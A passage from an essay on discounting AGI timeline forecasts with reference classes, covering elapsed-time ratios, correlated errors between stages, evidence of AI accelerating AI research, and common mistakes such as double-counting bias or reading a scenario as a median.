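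These figures assume that the event in every row eventually happens. If one in ten never happens as described, the chance of being on time falls from 36% to 33%. The median for the six-year row rises from 7.8 to 8.7 years, and its 80% range no longer has an upper end, because in the slowest tenth of outcomes the event never happens.

A 10% chance that a stage never arrives is a mild allowance. If stages failed at the 40% rate of the curriculum teams, the chance of being on time would be 22%. About two thirds of the events that RAND's panels forecast had not happened when Mullins scored them, though some may still happen. The risk also grows when stages depend on one another. If each of three stages needs the one before, and each has its own 10% chance of proving impossible, the last has a 27% chance of never arriving.

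### How the errors are linked

The table above uses one ratio for all three rows, so if the first interval takes twice as long as forecast, so do the others. The chance that all three two-year intervals are no longer than forecast is therefore 36%, the same as for one interval. If each interval has its own independent ratio, the chance is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 5%.

| Link between intervals | Chance that all three are no longer than forecast |
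|---|---|
| One shared ratio | 36% |
| Half of the variation shared | 14% |
| Independent ratios | 5% |

The link between stages also affects the last date. With independent ratios, the six-year row has a median of about nine years and an 80% range of about 5 to 17, compared with 7.8 years and 3 to 20 under the shared ratio. The range is narrower because slow and fast stages partly cancel out. The median is later because a slow stage can add many years, while a fast one can save at most the two years allotted to it. Someone who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance that everything arrives very early.

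Some causes of error affect every row. The forecaster may be an optimist, money for computing may run short, or AI may speed up all research. Other causes affect only one interval between rows, and the most disputed interval comes near the end of many AGI tables. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone. People who expect AGI late usually dispute this because they think the step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. On their view, quick progress in automating AI research should change the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher much more than the forecast for AGI.

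For most tables, it isn't plausible that every stage has the same ratio or that the ratios are fully independent. A reader who can't estimate how closely the ratios are linked can calculate the results with a shared ratio, with independent ratios, and with half the variation shared.

### Revising the ratio as rows fall due

Suppose the first row in the example arrives after 1.6 years instead of two, a ratio of 0.8. If all the rows share one ratio, the others should arrive after 3.2 and 4.8 years. If the ratios are independent, the early arrival leaves the median ratio for the remaining intervals at 1.3. If half of the variation is shared, the new median is halfway between 1.3 and 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, which is √(1.3 × 0.8), or about 1.02. Each remaining interval should then take about two years, as originally forecast.

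A reader can also revise the table while a stage is overdue, before it arrives. If the first stage still hasn't arrived after three years, its ratio must be above 1.5. Under the shared ratio, the median of the remaining values is about 2.4, which moves the six-year row's median to 14.2 years. If the first stage began with a one-in-ten chance of never happening, that chance rises to 21%.

### When a median ratio below 1 is reasonable

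The eight milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers whose outcomes are fairly clear provide a small reference class for digital tasks. Their elapsed-time ratios are:

| Milestone | Elapsed-time ratio |
|---|---|
| Publishable theorems, on a generous reading | 0.2 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | 0.26 |
| Simple Python code | 0.5 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 0.6 |
| World Series of Poker | 1 |
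| High-school history essay | 1 |
| Folding laundry | More than 1.3 |
| Angry Birds | More than 1.75 |

The median is about 0.8. Eight cases are far fewer than the recommended 20 to 30, and laundry isn't a digital task, but the result is enough to justify a second run of the example. The spread stays the same and the median ratio is now 0.8:

| Row due after | Discounted median | 80% range | Chance of arriving by the forecast date |
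|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 0.6–4.2 years | 62% |
| 4 years | 3.2 years | 1.2–8.4 years | 62% |
| 6 years | 4.8 years | 1.8–12.6 years | 62% |

If one in ten of the table's events never happens, the chance of an event arriving on time is 56%. The chance that all three intervals are no longer than forecast is 62% if they share the same ratio of actual to forecast length, and 23% if their ratios are independent. Even with a ratio that favours early arrival, the event forecast to take six years has a 10% chance of taking more than 12.

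Such a ratio is best justified for rows about test scores, mathematics and AI companies' revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts by several groups, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97% on the FrontierMath test in 2030, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

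The right ratio also depends on who made the forecast. Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly somewhat too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months, a ratio of between 1 and 3. Superforecasters were too cautious about the same field over the same period. Rows about the wider economy don't fit either pattern, because most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

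A discount based on a forecaster's past errors no longer applies once the forecaster has corrected their cause. Todd writes that his earlier estimates were too low partly because he had overlooked how test scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Applying a ratio of 0.8 to his later forecasts would probably make them too early.

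### Which past forecasts are comparable

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable. For AGI, those requirements conflict, because the broad class consists largely of old expert forecasts about other technologies and the narrow one contains only a few years of forecasts about AI.

#### The old record as a warning

Anyone who rejects the older record has to explain why today's experts should do better than earlier ones. Most of the events that RAND's panels predicted did not happen, and business insiders were the most optimistic respondents in the German and Austrian surveys. Flyvbjerg does not accept better methods alone as a reason, because forecasts of transport costs did not improve over 70 years even though planners spent heavily on better data and models. He would allow a smaller correction only if forecasters could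 show that they were significantly better than their predecessors.

People can always find a reason why their own project is different. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting a forecast away from the reference class can bring back the bias that the method removed, and accepts such adjustments only on strong evidence. Some evidence of this kind exists for AI, but people disagree about how much it proves.

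#### Measured trends

AI forecasters can work from measured trends, which RAND's panels mostly lacked. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

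Discounting can go wrong when a trend really has changed. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two rates. The textbook method recommends this, but it made his forecasts too slow.

A measured trend can only give a date for AGI if we know what point on the trend counts as AGI, and nobody knows what test score or task length that would be. METR's comparison of 2028 with 2049 shows how much can depend on an unmeasured assumption, even when everyone uses the same data. A trend is therefore a good reason to set aside the track record of past tables when a row predicts a test score, but a weaker reason when the row predicts AGI.

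#### Heavy investment

In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected four sources of progress to keep working until 2028, and so far they have: larger initial training, learning by trial and error, more computation while a model answers, and better software for running models as agents. The first three use a lot of computing power, so the argument depends on continued spending. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, whereas no government was ever willing to pay for a lunar base.

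Money removes one common cause of failure, but it does not make dates reliable. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, studied projects that had already secured enormous budgets, and nine in ten still cost more than planned. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute to slow, which would remove some of that advantage just as the table's later predictions come due.

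#### AI's part in AI research

No earlier technology did much of the work of inventing its successor. If AI now does, how long earlier technologies took to arrive could be a poor guide to when AGI will, whichever old forecasts we use. The main evidence that AI does this is that the pace of improvement at Anthropic has doubled, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes mostly to AI.

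Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and the quality of the algorithms. If computing grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments stays on trend, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's estimate.

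Tadepalli doubts that the speed-up is so large. By his calculation, if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep its best AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But the question compared that AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the true speed-up could be well above 1.3 and still far below twelve.

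Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic has probably given its more productive researchers more compute for experiments. A model he cites implies that doubling the growth of this compute would by itself speed up overall progress by 24%. If so, part of the acceleration comes from spending, which a company can't keep increasing at the same rate forever.

The measurement is uncertain too. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the central finding.

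The evidence supports a lower ratio for rows about automating AI research, even if Tadepalli is right about the size of the effect. His point about data from other fields still applies to the later rows.

#### Using both classes

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that comparable cases are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty at Open Philanthropy, where some grants depended on long-running trends continuing and others on events that had never happened. An AGI table often contains both kinds of claim, so each row can have its own reference class.

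A reader who finds both classes partly convincing for a row can give each some weight instead of choosing one. Weighting the two versions of the worked example equally gives a row a 49% chance of being on time. The six-year row then has a median of about six years, almost exactly the original forecast, and the discount appears only as a wider 80% range of about 2 to 17 years.

### How discounting goes wrong

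#### Counting the same bias twice

Forecasters often discount their own forecasts before publishing them. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already about 1.3 to 1.5 times as far away as the date from the original *AI 2027* model. A reader who multiplies the time to Lifland's date by another 1.3 to allow for unforeseen problems counts many of them twice.

Using the table's own progress can lead to the same mistake. A pace of 75% corresponds to a ratio of 1.33. Multiplying that by a class median of 1.3 gives 1.73, but both figures may measure the same optimism. The pace should be used to update the class ratio, as the first row was in the worked example, rather than to multiply it.

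Readers usually don't need to add separate allowances for funding cuts, accidents or technical surprises either, because the results of past cases already include such problems. A further 10% allowance for events that never happen counts them twice if the reader already ranked such events as very late when calculating the class median.

#### Treating a scenario as a median

*AI 2027* puts the arrival of the superhuman coder 23 months after publication, in a scenario that Astral Codex Ten placed among the fastest fifth of plausible futures. A reader who mistook that date for a median and multiplied the wait by 1.3 to be cautious would get 30 months, or October 2027, which is still more than two years earlier than Lifland's own median.

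Discounting should start from the authors' medians. If they published none, the spread can be used to estimate them roughly. With the spread in the worked example, if a milestone has only a 20% chance of arriving before a given date, its median date is 1.9 times as far away. For the superhuman coder, this puts the median 43 months away, in November 2028, which is within a month of the original model's median.

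#### Forgetting how the table became famous

Readers rarely see a random sample of forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters are right on average, but each makes an independent error with the same spread as in the worked example. The earliest of their ten dates will typically be about a third as far away as the event is. If journalists report only that date, their readers see a forecast with a ratio of about 3, even though the group has no bias. Real forecasters share information, which makes the effect smaller.

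Flyvbjerg found something similar in public works, where the projects that look best on paper win approval and then go furthest over budget. The evidence for AI is thin. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest predictions, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and the site chose which predictions counted as loud.

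A famous forecast can still be accurate. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of recent progress. He also recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success with famous mathematics problems, a prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Readers can compare a famous forecast with less prominent ones from the same period. If it gives the earliest dates of many, it needs a larger discount than the group's median forecast.

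#### Reading a late date as safe

In the first version of the worked example, the six-year row has a discounted median of 7.8 years. The milestone in that row has a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 19% chance within four. Someone who needs four years to prepare and puts off starting because the median is nearly eight years away is accepting almost a one-in-five chance of being too late.

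Which part of the range matters depends on the consequences of being wrong. In Flyvbjerg's figures for British roads, a planner who accepts a 50% risk of overspending adds 15% to the budget, while one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 32%. With an AGI table, whether it is more cautious to plan for an early or a late date depends on the user. A government that accepts a 20% risk of being unprepared for the milestone in the six-year row should be ready after about four years. A company that needs the technology to repay a loan, and accepts a 20% risk of default, should arrange to survive for almost 15 years without it.
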